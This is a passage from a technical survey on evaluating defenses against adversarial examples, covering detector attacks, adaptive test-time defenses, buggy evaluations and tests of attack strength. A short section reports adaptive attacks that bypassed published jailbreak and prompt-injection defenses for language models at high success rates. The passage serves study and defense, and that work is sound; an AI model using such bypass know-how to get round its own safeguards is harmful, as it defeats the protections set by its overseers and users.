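$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\; L(f(x'),t)+\lambda\,g(x')$$

Here *t* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and *L* falls as the classifier *f* gets closer to predicting *t*. The detector score *g* is positive when the detector rejects the image, and λ sets the weight given to *g*.

Suppose the budget contains these three images (the values are made up):

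| Image | *L* | *g* | Outcome | Sum at λ = 1 | Sum at λ = 0.1 | Sum at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −10 | Right label, accepted | −8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| B | 0.1 | −1 | Wrong label, accepted: the attack succeeds | −0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.4 | Wrong label, rejected | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.014 |

At λ = 1 a perfect optimizer returns A, which passes the detector very easily but still has the right label. At λ = 0.01 it returns C. It finds B only if λ lies between about 0.06 and 0.21, and the attacker doesn't know that range beforehand. Bryniarski and colleagues add that the right λ may change during the search, in which case no fixed value works throughout. They call the failure in row A perturbation waste, because the attack has used its budget on a condition that the image already met.

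Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, drops the sum. At each step, the attack follows the classifier's gradient if the current label isn't *t* yet, and the detector's gradient otherwise. The multi-targeted attack on Asymmetrical Adversarial Training switched between its goals similarly.

Selective steps can still get in each other's way. The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so a step that fools the classifier makes the image more suspicious, and the next step undoes the first. Orthogonal PGD removes the conflicting part of each step:

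$$\text{step}=\begin{cases}\nabla L-\mathrm{proj}_{\nabla g}\nabla L & \text{if the label is not yet } t\\[2pt] \nabla g-\mathrm{proj}_{\nabla L}\nabla g & \text{if the label is } t\end{cases}\qquad \mathrm{proj}_{u}v=\frac{v\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u$$

The projection is the part of one gradient that lies along the other, and the attacker subtracts the resulting step from the image. Take ∇*L* = (3, 1) and ∇*g* = (−2, 1). A plain step against ∇*L* lowers *L* by 10 units, times the step size, but raises the detector score by 5. The projection of ∇*L* on ∇*g* is (2, −1), which leaves (1, 2). A step against (1, 2) lowers *L* by 5 and leaves *g* unchanged, at least for small steps. (The formula printed in the paper has the two gradients in the projection swapped, although the text describes the version above. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), on training detectors adversarially, repeats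 the printed form.)

### Four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors from security, vision and AI conferences that nobody had broken.

- The Honeypot defense trains the network to react strongly to a few small patterns. Gradient attacks drift toward these patterns because they are an easy way to change the label, and the detector rejects images whose activations resemble them. A single-step attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector told the attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly.
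- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognize attacked images from the first network's activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a copy that sees a transformed image. Its designers expected adversarial examples to lie near sharply curved decision boundaries, where the two would disagree.
- The steganalysis detector borrows from the search for messages hidden in pictures. It records how the differences between neighboring pixels follow one another, which adversarial noise disturbs.

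Each attack targeted one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any misclassification. An attack succeeded only if the classifier chose that class and the detector accepted the image.

| Detector | Success rate in the original evaluation | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Better of the two, ε = 0.031 | The same, with half of clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
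| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis (orthogonal only) | 3% | – | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

The thresholds in the middle three columns reject 5% of clean images. Rejecting half of them, as in the last column, would make a classifier nearly useless, and most attacks still got through. (For Honeypot, the paper's text gives over 99.9% in that setting, against 92% in its table.)

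Bryniarski and colleagues' summary of 0% accuracy and 0% detection holds at ε = 0.031 with 5% false positives. At ε = 0.01, Dense Layer Analysis still stopped 17% of attacks. This was also the only case where the orthogonal version did much worse than the selective one. That may be because, when the two gradients partly agree, the projection discards part of the step that would have helped with both goals.

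The steganalysis result is the weakest of the four because Bryniarski and colleagues did not attack the published detector. That detector ran in MATLAB and used a classifier with no useful gradient, so they rewrote it and replaced the classifier with a small neural network. They showed that an attacker can fake the pixel statistics. For the other three defenses they used the original trained models, and the Honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis teams confirmed that the attacked images evaded their detectors.

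Orthogonal PGD is a general method, but Bryniarski and colleagues discourage running it routinely on every new detector. The attack fixes perturbation waste, and a future detector may withstand it for some other reason.

### Defenses that adapt at test time

An ordinary classifier is static, which means its weights stay the same for every image. Some defenses instead run an optimization for each image, either to clean it before classification or to adjust the model's weights or activations. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-evaluated nine of these defenses on CIFAR-10 and also measured the static model inside each one, to show what the extra computation adds.

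| Defense | What it does for each image | Reported | Re-evaluated | Static model alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Sends features through a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Close-loop control (ε = 2/255) | Shifts the activations of every layer | 50% | 5.6% | 0% | 59× |
| HD | Changes the image to raise the loss for all classes together | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
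| Anti-adversaries | Makes the model more confident in its first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | Cleans the image until two altered copies get similar outputs | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | Moves the image toward what a second network considers clean | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | The same, in several steps | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
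| Reversal by natural supervision | Cleans the image by comparing it with others | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP | Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0% | 176× |

The budget is 8/255 unless the table gives another. Five of the defenses were added to models that were already robust, and none improved them. Four scored slightly lower than the underlying model. For three of these the gap is one or two points on about 1,000 images, so it is safer to conclude that they did not help than that they did harm. AID-purifier lost 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and a similar amount on CIFAR-100. It seemed to help on SVHN (photographed house numbers), where it kept 25% accuracy under a longer attack, compared with 10.5% for its static model. That static model was unusually weak, though, since ordinary adversarial training gives over 40% there.

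The other four started from models with little or no robustness. ADP gained the most, from 0% to 33.7%, but stayed well below the best static models. Croce and colleagues did not train a static model with the same total compute, but they note that a defense that takes 176 times as long to run should have to justify the extra time.

#### What the original evaluations got wrong

Seven of the nine original evaluations relied wholly or largely on examples transferred from static models, so the attacks ignored the defense.

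The transfers were also flawed because several designers had used AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks whose software returns the original image whenever it fails to change the label. When the static model resisted most attacks, most of the "adversarial" images sent to the defense were therefore unaltered. Croce and colleagues kept the failed attempts instead, since an image pushed close to a decision boundary may cross it once the defense alters the image. This change lowered SODEF's robust accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2% and that of one HD model from 69.2% to 65.9%. Attacking HD directly lowered accuracy by a few more points.

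There were warning signs in at least six of the papers.

- For self-supervised purification, the single-step attack often beat PGD, which fails the first check in the 2018 list.
- For HD, PGD often beat AutoAttack, although AutoAttack contains stronger versions of PGD. The evaluation of reversal by natural supervision had the same oddity, with 67.79% under AutoAttack and 64.64% under PGD. The software's habit of returning unchanged images explains both.
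- For reversal by natural supervision and AID-purifier, the designers' adaptive attacks did no better than attacks that ignored the defense.
- For ATLD+, examples made on the defense's own static model were weaker than examples made on a different model, which suggests that the static model masks its gradients.
- For anti-adversaries, an attack that uses only the predicted label left 86.0% accuracy with the defense and 86.0% without it, when clean accuracy was 88.0%. Gradient attacks reduce that static model to under 64%, so the label-only attack had hardly worked on anything.

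The design of Anti-adversaries alone gives reason to doubt it. The defense takes the model's prediction and then alters the image to make the model more confident in it. Raising confidence in a label cannot change the label, except through rounding errors, so an image that fools the static model also fools the defended one. Any measured gain has to come from masking, because the cross-entropy loss is almost flat when confidence is near its maximum everywhere. Its designers had noted that transferred adversarial examples get around it. Croce and colleagues ran a more efficient label-only attack with 10,000 queries and measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the defense.

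The paper that introduced close-loop control argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to push the defense's corrections toward zero, and because the gradient of the whole optimization was too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues did neither. They let the defense compute its corrections, treated them as constants, and took the gradient of the final pass through the network. With the same 20 steps of PGD, accuracy in their own copy of the defense dropped from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD brought it to 5.6%. They had to train that copy because no model had been released and some settings were undocumented. It never quite reached the 50% reported in the paper, so the size of the drop is less certain than the fact that the defense failed.

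Croce and colleagues used a slightly different approximation to attack self-supervised purification. BPDA with the identity function uses only the gradient at the final, cleaned image. They averaged that gradient with the gradients at all the intermediate images, which steers the whole cleaning process toward a wrong label. After 1,000 attack steps, robust accuracy was 3.7%.

ADP's designers mistakenly used BPDA to bypass the purification loop when computing gradients, although the loop is short and consists of ordinary network passes that software can differentiate. Croce and colleagues computed the true gradient instead, averaging 200 gradients per step to reduce noise, and halved the defense's accuracy in ten steps. Newer defenses purify images with diffusion models, and in *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu also attribute their apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients and improper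 evaluation protocols.

The most effective attack differed from one defense to the next, but every technique came from earlier work. That agrees with what Tramèr and colleagues had concluded two years before. Croce and colleagues extended the 2019 checklist with steps for this kind of defense. One step is to run black-box attacks on both the defense and its static model and check whether the defense does better, a comparison that would have exposed several of the nine.

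### Sabre

Asymmetrical Adversarial Training was broken although its paper had shown no warning signs. Sabre is a defense that filters adversarial noise out of images. Its paper had clear warning signs, but IEEE S&P, one of the main security conferences, still accepted it for 2024.

Nicholas Carlini re-evaluated Sabre in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024). He found significant flaws in the published evaluation and clear signs of gradient masking, which he traced to a bug in the evaluation code. The code unnecessarily wrapped the defense in BPDA. After Carlini fixed a single line, Sabre's robust accuracy was 0%.

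Sabre's designers responded by adding a component that their paper had not described. The new version contained a second bug, and when Carlini modified one more line, robust accuracy fell below the baseline. After he put his paper online, they changed the defense again, and he brought robust accuracy back to 0% by commenting out one line during the attack.

Carlini (2024) also broke a second defense in *yet another broken defense*, a blog post about the case. Both defenses claim robustness on MNIST, and he gives about 95% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 as an example of a strong claim on that dataset.

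A bug of this kind is hard to spot by reading a paper, because the paper can describe the attack correctly. Only the bug's effect on the results is visible, and sanity checks detect such effects. Sabre failed those checks, but a designer or reviewer would have had to treat the failure as a reason to inspect the code.

### Diagnostics as evidence

Some recent papers offer a passed diagnostic test as evidence that a defense does not mask its gradients. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025), accepted as a poster at ICLR 2026, is a careful example. Its defense puts four small trainable filters in front of a fixed ImageNet classifier and picks one at random for every pass. Training pushes the gradients through different filters to point in different directions, so an attacker who averages over the filters should get a weak, unclear signal.

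Guesmi and Shafique distinguish this from masking, since every filter is differentiable. They checked the claim with two measurements on a vision transformer. The first was the length of the gradient, which had a median of 1.67 and was seldom below 0.44 or above 5.72. The second compares the slope that the gradient predicts with the slope one measures by taking a small step:

$$\Delta_v=\left|\,v\cdot\nabla L(x)-\frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}\,\right|$$

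Here *v* is a random unit vector and η is the step size, which ranges from 0.01 down to 0.0001. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they took as a sign that the gradients were informative. They also plotted the loss around an image and found that the surface was smooth.

The gradient lengths do rule out vanishing and exploding gradients. The other two results support less than they seem to.

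- The mismatch is small, but so is the slope. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for this model, has about 150,000 numbers, and a random direction in so large a space is almost perpendicular to any gradient. The slope along it is typically about 1.67 divided by the square root of 150,000, or 0.004. A mismatch of 0.005 to 0.008 is as large as that, so by this estimate a gradient of zero would have scored about as well.
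- Both measurements use the same random filters for every evaluation they compare. This is sensible for reducing noise, but it hides the property in question, which is that another draw of filters gives a different gradient.
- The steps are tiny. At ε = 4/255 the attacker can move such an image by about 6 in ℓ2 norm. The finite-difference check moves it by 0.01 at most, and the plotted surface extends less than 0.02 from the image.

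The more informative result is in the paper's appendix. Guesmi and Shafique varied how many random draws of the filters the attacker averages at each step of EOT, and measured the accuracy of the same transformer:

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

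DRIFT's main results use 5 draws at 4/255 and give 56.74% accuracy under PGD. With 20 draws, accuracy is 38.57%, and the last doubling, from 10 to 20 draws, lowered it by almost 6 points. The attack therefore fails the convergence check, and DRIFT's robust accuracy is 38.57% or less. The reported 81.96% at 1/255 is also odd because it is higher than the model's clean accuracy of 80.48%. The two figures may come from different sets of images.

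The main text highlights another attack, which combines EOT with BPDA and left that model with 64.17% accuracy. BPDA weakens the attack here, as it did for ADP, because it replaces a correct gradient with an approximate one. With only four filters, the attacker does not need random draws and could compute the exact average of all four gradients with less computation than five draws take.

Guesmi and Shafique also give a theorem that bounds how well an attack transfers between filters when their gradients disagree. The theorem covers only changes made against a single filter, so it does not apply to an attacker who uses EOT to optimize against all the filters together. Their ablation shows that the disagreement matters a great deal. On one network, adversarial training of the filters alone left 3.70% accuracy under adaptive PGD, and adding the terms that separate the gradients raised it to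 53.78%. Either those terms removed adversarial examples or they made them harder for a five-draw attack to find. A gradient-free attack on the whole defense would help to tell which, but they report their only gradient-free attack, Square, among the attacks that ignore the defense.

No one seems to have published a re-evaluation of DRIFT, and a defense that keeps 38.57% accuracy under the strongest attack tried is not broken. Its diagnostics show that a gradient exists and has a reasonable size, but they can't rule out adversarial examples that the attack missed.

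*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. Its classifier labels Windows programs as harmful or harmless from 2,381 features. The classifier runs ten times with random neurons switched off, and when the runs disagree, it also uses a second set of features and rounds the inputs more coarsely. The defense reduces the rate at which adversarial examples evade detection from 72.3% to 34.4%.

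| Attack | Success rate with the defense |
|---|---|
| Single-step, ε = 0.3 | 31.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 | 35.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 37.2% |
| AutoPGD, which sets its own step size | 31.2% |
| PGD limited to valid program files | 35.0% |
| BPDA with EOT | 31.5% |
| Square, gradient-free | 24.3% |
| HopSkipJump, label-only | 18.7% |

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi take the similar rates as a sign of genuine robustness rather than gradient masking. The order of the results partly supports this, since black-box attacks did worse than white-box ones. But the rates would also be similar if all the attacks failed for a common reason, as PGD and the gradient-free SPSA attack did against adversarial interpolation training. Rounding and random neurons are two such reasons, since they hamper both gradient and query attacks.

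The adaptive attack deserves the most weight, but it succeeded less often than the plain Carlini–Wagner attack, 31.5% against 37.2%. As with ME-Net's custom attacks, that suggests the adaptive attack was poor. It was also limited to 50 queries. The black-box attacks had 3,000 and 5,000, which is very few against a randomized model. The paper credits its resistance to the Carlini–Wagner attack to "gradient disruption caused by our adaptive quantization mechanism", which is close to how gradient masking is defined. None of this proves that the defense fails. The table shows that a good attack would succeed at least 37.2% of the time, but it gives no upper bound.

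### Language models

Defenses for language models have fared similarly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed twelve defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in the material a model reads). Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defenses, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of them. Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed all eight defenses they tested, with attack success rates above 50%.

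## Can a test of the attack itself catch what the checks miss?

A failed sanity check rarely shows what went wrong with the attack. Two papers, both co-authored by Nicholas Carlini, try to test the attack more directly. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues) takes measurements inside the attack while it runs. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues) runs the attack on a problem known to have a solution.

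### Measuring an attack while it runs

Pintor and colleagues examined each stage of a gradient attack, from the starting image to the image it returns, and listed six ways it can fail. They also considered attacks that take their steps on a surrogate, or substitute model, and then send the result to the defense. For each failure, they suggested a fix and defined an indicator that software can compute without human judgment.

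| Failure | The indicator fires when | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | BPDA |
| Stochastic gradients | The loss varies by 10% or more within a tiny distance of the image | EOT |
| Implementation error | The attack visited an adversarial example but returned an image that fails | Return the best image visited |
| Non-converging attack | The last 10 steps brought 1% or more of the total improvement | Larger steps, or more of them |
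| Non-adaptive attack | The returned image fools the surrogate but not the defense | Write a loss that covers the whole defense |
| Unreachable misclassification | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

Two of the indicators need a threshold. For stochastic gradients, the evaluator computes

$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\;1\right)$$

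where *L*₀ is the loss at the image and *L*₁ to *L_s* are the losses at *s* = 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001. If the loss is 2 at the image and typically differs by 0.02 at its neighbors, *V* is 1% and the indicator stays silent.

For convergence, the evaluator records the best loss found up to each step, written L̂, and computes

$$D(x)=\frac{\left|\hat{L}^{(n)}-\hat{L}^{(n-k)}\right|}{\max_i\hat{L}^{(i)}-\min_i\hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

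where *n* is the number of steps and *k* = 10. In this formula a lower loss means a more successful attack. Suppose the best loss falls from 5 to 1 over 100 steps and stood at 1.2 after step 90. The last ten steps then brought 0.2 of a total improvement of 4, which is 5%, so the indicator fires. A ten-step attack fires it whenever the loss moves at all, because the last ten steps are the entire run.

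Before running the attack, the evaluator computes the two gradient indicators on ten images, and applies BPDA or EOT if either detects a problem on any of them. The evaluator then runs the attack on all images and computes the indicators for implementation errors, convergence and non-adaptive attacks. If none of these detects a problem and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries an unconstrained attack on ten images.

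Several of the indicators automate existing checks. The 2018 list already included a failed unbounded attack as a warning sign, and the convergence indicator serves the same purpose as doubling the number of steps but needs only one run. Pintor and colleagues also identified a new problem, an implementation error in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks). The code returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original attack on k-Winners-Take-All, whose loss jumps up and down, PGD had found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images.

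### Seven defenses and six benchmark models

Pintor and colleagues reran the original evaluations of seven defenses on 100 test images each, then applied the fixes that the indicators pointed to.

| Defense | Indicators that fired | Original accuracy | After the fixes | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (trains a network whose outputs saturate) | Shattered gradients, unreachable misclassification | 95% | 1% | Attacked the logits directly |
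| k-Winners-Take-All | Stochastic gradients, implementation error, non-convergence, unreachable misclassification | 67% | 9% | Averaged over 2,000 noisy copies, returned the best image, took more steps |
| Input transformations | Stochastic gradients, implementation error, non-convergence | 32% | 0% | The same |
| Ensemble Diversity | Non-convergence, unreachable misclassification | 48% | 0% | 100 steps instead of 10 |
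| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector only) | Non-convergence, unreachable misclassification | 77% | 1% | Restored the sign function, took 100 steps |
| JPEG compression, with an extra layer that distorts the outputs | Shattered gradients, then non-adaptive attack | 74% | 1% | BPDA, and examples with high confidence |
| Deep Neural Rejection (adds a "reject" class) | Non-convergence, unreachable misclassification | 75% | 3% | More steps, and a loss that avoids the reject class |

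The paper tests distillation on MNIST but gives the perturbation budget as 0.5 in one place and 0.3 in another. At 0.5, any classifier's accuracy should fall to chance, so the drop is evidence against the defense only if the budget was 0.3.

Pintor and colleagues chose six of the seven defenses because researchers had already broken them. The other, Deep Neural Rejection, was a new break. They also drew up the list of failures partly from earlier re-evaluations of the same defenses, so the table shows that the indicators recognize known problems but gives little evidence of how often they would catch unfamiliar ones.

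The repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All still triggered two indicators, suggesting that the defense's robust accuracy was below 9%. Tramèr and colleagues had indeed already reduced it to 0.16% or less. As a control, Pintor and colleagues attacked an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. PGD left 0% and 48% accuracy, and no indicator fired. They had set the two thresholds on these same models, but the exact values mattered little. *V* averaged 41% and 100% on the two defenses with noisy gradients and at most 3.1% on the others.

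They then ran AutoPGD with two different losses on six image classifiers from recent papers. Five of the classifiers came from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models. The unreachable-misclassification indicator fired for all six. For five of the models, the unconstrained attack failed on two to five images out of ten, and accuracy at 8/255 was between 47% and 65%. The sixth, by Stutz and colleagues, kept 90% accuracy, and the unconstrained attack failed on all ten images.

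Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, but they did not repair the attacks, so their results don't show how far the accuracies would fall. An unconstrained attack can get stuck far from the original image, in a flat region that an attack limited to 8/255 never enters. This failure is real, but it may have little effect on the accuracy that the benchmark reports. Zimmermann and colleagues list one of the six, a model that Rebuffi and colleagues trained on augmented data, among the variants of adversarial training that had held up over time. There is much more reason to doubt Stutz and colleagues' model.

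Outside image classification, the indicators flagged a published attack against MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware. They did not flag attacks against an Android malware detector or a network that recognizes spoken words.

### When every indicator is silent

Pintor and colleagues warn that a different and stronger attack may still lower the accuracy even if no indicator fires. They compare this to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

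The worked example in the second section is such a case. Moving along a coordinate that has no effect on the label improves the attack's loss. The gradient exists, the loss is smooth, the attack converges, there is no surrogate, no adversarial example lies on the attack's path, and the attack succeeds once the budget is unlimited. The loss starts at zero and *V* divides by it, so a constant must be added first. None of the six indicators would then flag the attack, even though it has to move the input twice as far as necessary.

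The indicator for non-adaptive attacks was meant to help with this kind of problem, but it only covers attackers who use a surrogate. It is also ambiguous against a detector. It fires when the detector rejects an attack that fools the classifier, which can happen because the attack is weak or because the detector is good. Pintor and colleagues concede that the remedy, a loss that accounts for every component, is "a non-trivial step to automate". They say much the same about changing the loss to escape a bad local minimum. Four of the six fixes are therefore close to mechanical, and the other two need someone who understands the defense.

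Measurements along an attack's path may also look normal for models that differ greatly in robustness. Durgule (2026, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 images for each of several small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The average loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients were similar for adversarially trained models with different robust accuracy. The number of steps before the predicted label changed distinguished these models better. The study is small and uses an easy dataset, but its results are consistent with the limits that Pintor and colleagues describe.

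### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues call measurements like these passive and propose an active test. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist within the budget, then run the original attack on the altered model. If the attack fails to find an adversarial example, it was too weak to support a claim of robustness. They call this the binarization test because the altered model has only two classes.

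Most classifiers consist of a feature extractor *f*\*, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a linear last layer, which turns those numbers into class scores. The test keeps *f*\* and replaces the last layer:

$$h(x)=w\cdot f^*(x)+b$$

The altered model gives an image label 1 if *h* is positive and label 0 otherwise. For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

1. Draw 999 random points inside the budget, leaving a gap of 5% of ε at the edge, and add the clean image. These 1,000 inner points get label 0.
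2. Draw one random corner of the budget, an image in which every pixel has changed by exactly ε up or down. This boundary point gets label 1.
3. Compute the features of all 1,001 points and train *w* and *b* to separate the two labels. If they can't be separated perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale *w* so that the scores have about the same range as the original model's, because some attacks fail merely because the logits are very large or very small.
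5. Shift *b* until the decision boundary lies almost at the boundary point, 99.9% of the way there from the nearest inner point.
6. Run the original attack on *h*, starting from the clean image.

The clean image has label 0 and the boundary point has label 1, so an adversarial example exists. The attack succeeds if it finds that point or any other image within the budget that gets label 1. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

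A high score is informative only if the task was hard, so the evaluator also runs a random attack, which draws about as many points from the perturbation budget as the real attack uses queries. Zimmermann and colleagues drew 200 points inside the budget and 200 at its corners. A score of 0.97 is informative if the random attack scores 0.05, but not if the random attack scores 0.90.

The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner points or by moving the decision boundary closer to the boundary point, which leaves less room for adversarial examples. Adding boundary points makes it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues varied the difficulty for three attacks on a defense by Mustafa and colleagues. The original PGD attack had left the defense with 32.32% accuracy, AutoPGD with 8.16%, and FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, with 0.71%. As the test got harder, the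 test scores of PGD and AutoPGD fell, while FAB still succeeded every time.

The recommended procedure starts with the hardest setting and eases it until the attack scores almost perfectly, then compares that score with a random attack's. If no setting gives a near-perfect score, the attack fails the test. Designers who test their own evaluation have a motive to make the test too easy, so the comparison with the random attack is important.

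### Detectors need two tests

When a defense includes a detector, Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack twice. In the regular test, the evaluator redraws the boundary point until the detector accepts it, which guarantees that an undetected adversarial example exists. The evaluator also supplies points with label 1 that the detector accepts but that lie outside the budget, at 1.75 times ε, because feature matching attacks need clean-looking images to copy.

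The regular test does not change the detector, which its designers tuned for the original classes. The detector may hardly ever reject anything in the new two-class problem, in which case an attack that ignores it would pass the test.

The inverted test closes this gap by reversing the detector's decisions, so the attacker has to find a misclassified image that the original detector *does* flag. An attack has to pass both tests. One that ignores the detector cannot steer toward or away from flagged images, so it should do badly on at least one of them.

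### Eleven of thirteen evaluations failed

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses using 512 CIFAR-10 images, which took about 2,500 GPU hours. For each defense, they scored the original attack and a better one that had broken the defense.

| Original attack | Better attack | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Passed | Thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All, error-correcting codes, Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, The Odds are Odd, ML-LOO, a defense by Sarkar and colleagues |
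| Failed | Failed, but broke the defense | Mixup Inference, Honeypot, adversarial interpolation training, the defense by Mustafa and colleagues |
| Passed | Passed | EMPIR, feature scattering |

Nine of the eleven defenses whose original attack failed the test had already been broken. The test flagged the attacks on the other two, ML-LOO and the defense by Sarkar and colleagues, before anyone had re-evaluated those defenses.

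Sarkar and colleagues trained their network with guidance from a second, teacher network. Their attack scored 0.04, so it missed the planted example 96% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues then read the code and found that batch normalization, which rescales activations using running averages, kept updating those averages during the attack, so the model changed while it was being attacked. With the averages frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

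ML-LOO is a detector that looks at how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. The original attack targeted only the classifier and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a PGD attack that fools the classifier while matching the features of a clean image. This attack scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

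The binarization test can catch flaws that the checks miss. It flagged the original evaluation of The Odds are Odd, a paper with no visible warning sign. It also flagged the original evaluation of adversarial interpolation training, on which Ma and colleagues had run all five of the 2018 checks without finding a clear sign of masking. A third flagged defense, Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, had no adaptive test and no suspicious result in its paper.

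The four better attacks that failed the test are harder to interpret. A low score casts doubt on a claim that a defense is robust, but an attack that cuts a defense's accuracy to a few percent has broken it, whatever the attack's score. Zimmermann and colleagues take the low scores as a hint that even stronger attacks exist. Tramèr and colleagues had already said that their attack on Mixup Inference could be made stronger.

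### The flawed evaluations that passed

EMPIR's original attack scored perfectly on the binarization test, even though EMPIR's designers had called it with the wrong label. The attack pushed each image away from the model's predicted class instead of the true class. When the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake, which raised the measured accuracy. The test missed this error because its altered model classifies every clean image correctly, so the predicted and true labels always match. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the binarization test to a unit test, which checks one part of a program by itself, and the error to an integration bug, a mistake in connecting parts that work.

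Feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training by Zhang and Wang, passed because the test was too easy. Even after Zimmermann and colleagues raised the number of inner points from 999 to 9,999, the random attack that serves as the baseline succeeded on more than 75% of images, which showed that the pass meant little. They suspect that many more inner points would have made the test hard enough.

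### Why a planted example is easier to find

Both passes come from differences between the altered model and the real one. Most of the other differences help the attack.

With two classes, the attacker doesn't have to choose which wrong class to aim for, so PGD can't climb toward one that never overtakes the right class, as it does in the linear example of Gowal and colleagues. The cross-entropy loss is also always consistent with two classes, unlike in the three-class example of Xia and colleagues, because it rises only when the wrong class's score rises relative to the right one's. An attack that fails on the ten-class model for either reason can therefore succeed on the two-class one.

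The test also uses a new last layer, trained only to distinguish random noise of one size from random noise at the edge of the budget, not to resist attacks. A defense that trains its whole network against attacks protects the original labels, which the test discards. If the defense's original last layer hampered the attack, replacing it may remove that obstacle, although rescaling the scores preserves one common form of it.

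Zimmermann and colleagues note that even a strong attack can fail the test if the evaluator tunes it so aggressively that the planted example is harder to find than a natural one. They advise more caution about making the test too easy, however, because trusting a weak attack does more damage. In practice, a clear failure is good evidence against an evaluation, and a pass removes one reason to doubt it.

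The binarization test also needs a model with a replaceable last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to error-correcting codes by training several two-class layers, and to Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy by using two of its target vectors. They think adapting it to a nearest-neighbor classifier would be manageable. Generative classifiers like those Li and colleagues built might be hard or impossible to convert. The score excludes images whose points a linear layer can't separate. Zimmermann and colleagues ask designers of unusual defenses to write their own tests, but these designers are the ones who most need an independent test.

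### Later use

The binarization test has since worked on a defense outside the original thirteen. Ensemble Everything Everywhere feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers using CrossMax, a rule meant to ignore outliers. An unbounded attack on it produced recognizable pictures of the target class, which had seemed good evidence that its gradients were informative. But in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the original evaluation code passed the binarization test only 60% of the time. They then attacked a version that averaged the layers without CrossMax, added EOT, and transferred the results to the real defense. Robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Carlini and Tramèr, who helped design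 the test, were on this team, so the case shows that the test is useful but not that defense designers have adopted it.

The first version of that re-evaluation had a bug of its own. The attack ran in stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's result, so the total change could greatly exceed the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the error. A planted example would not expose such a bug unless the test code measured the distance separately, because an attack that exceeds its budget finds planted examples more easily. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with an independent script.

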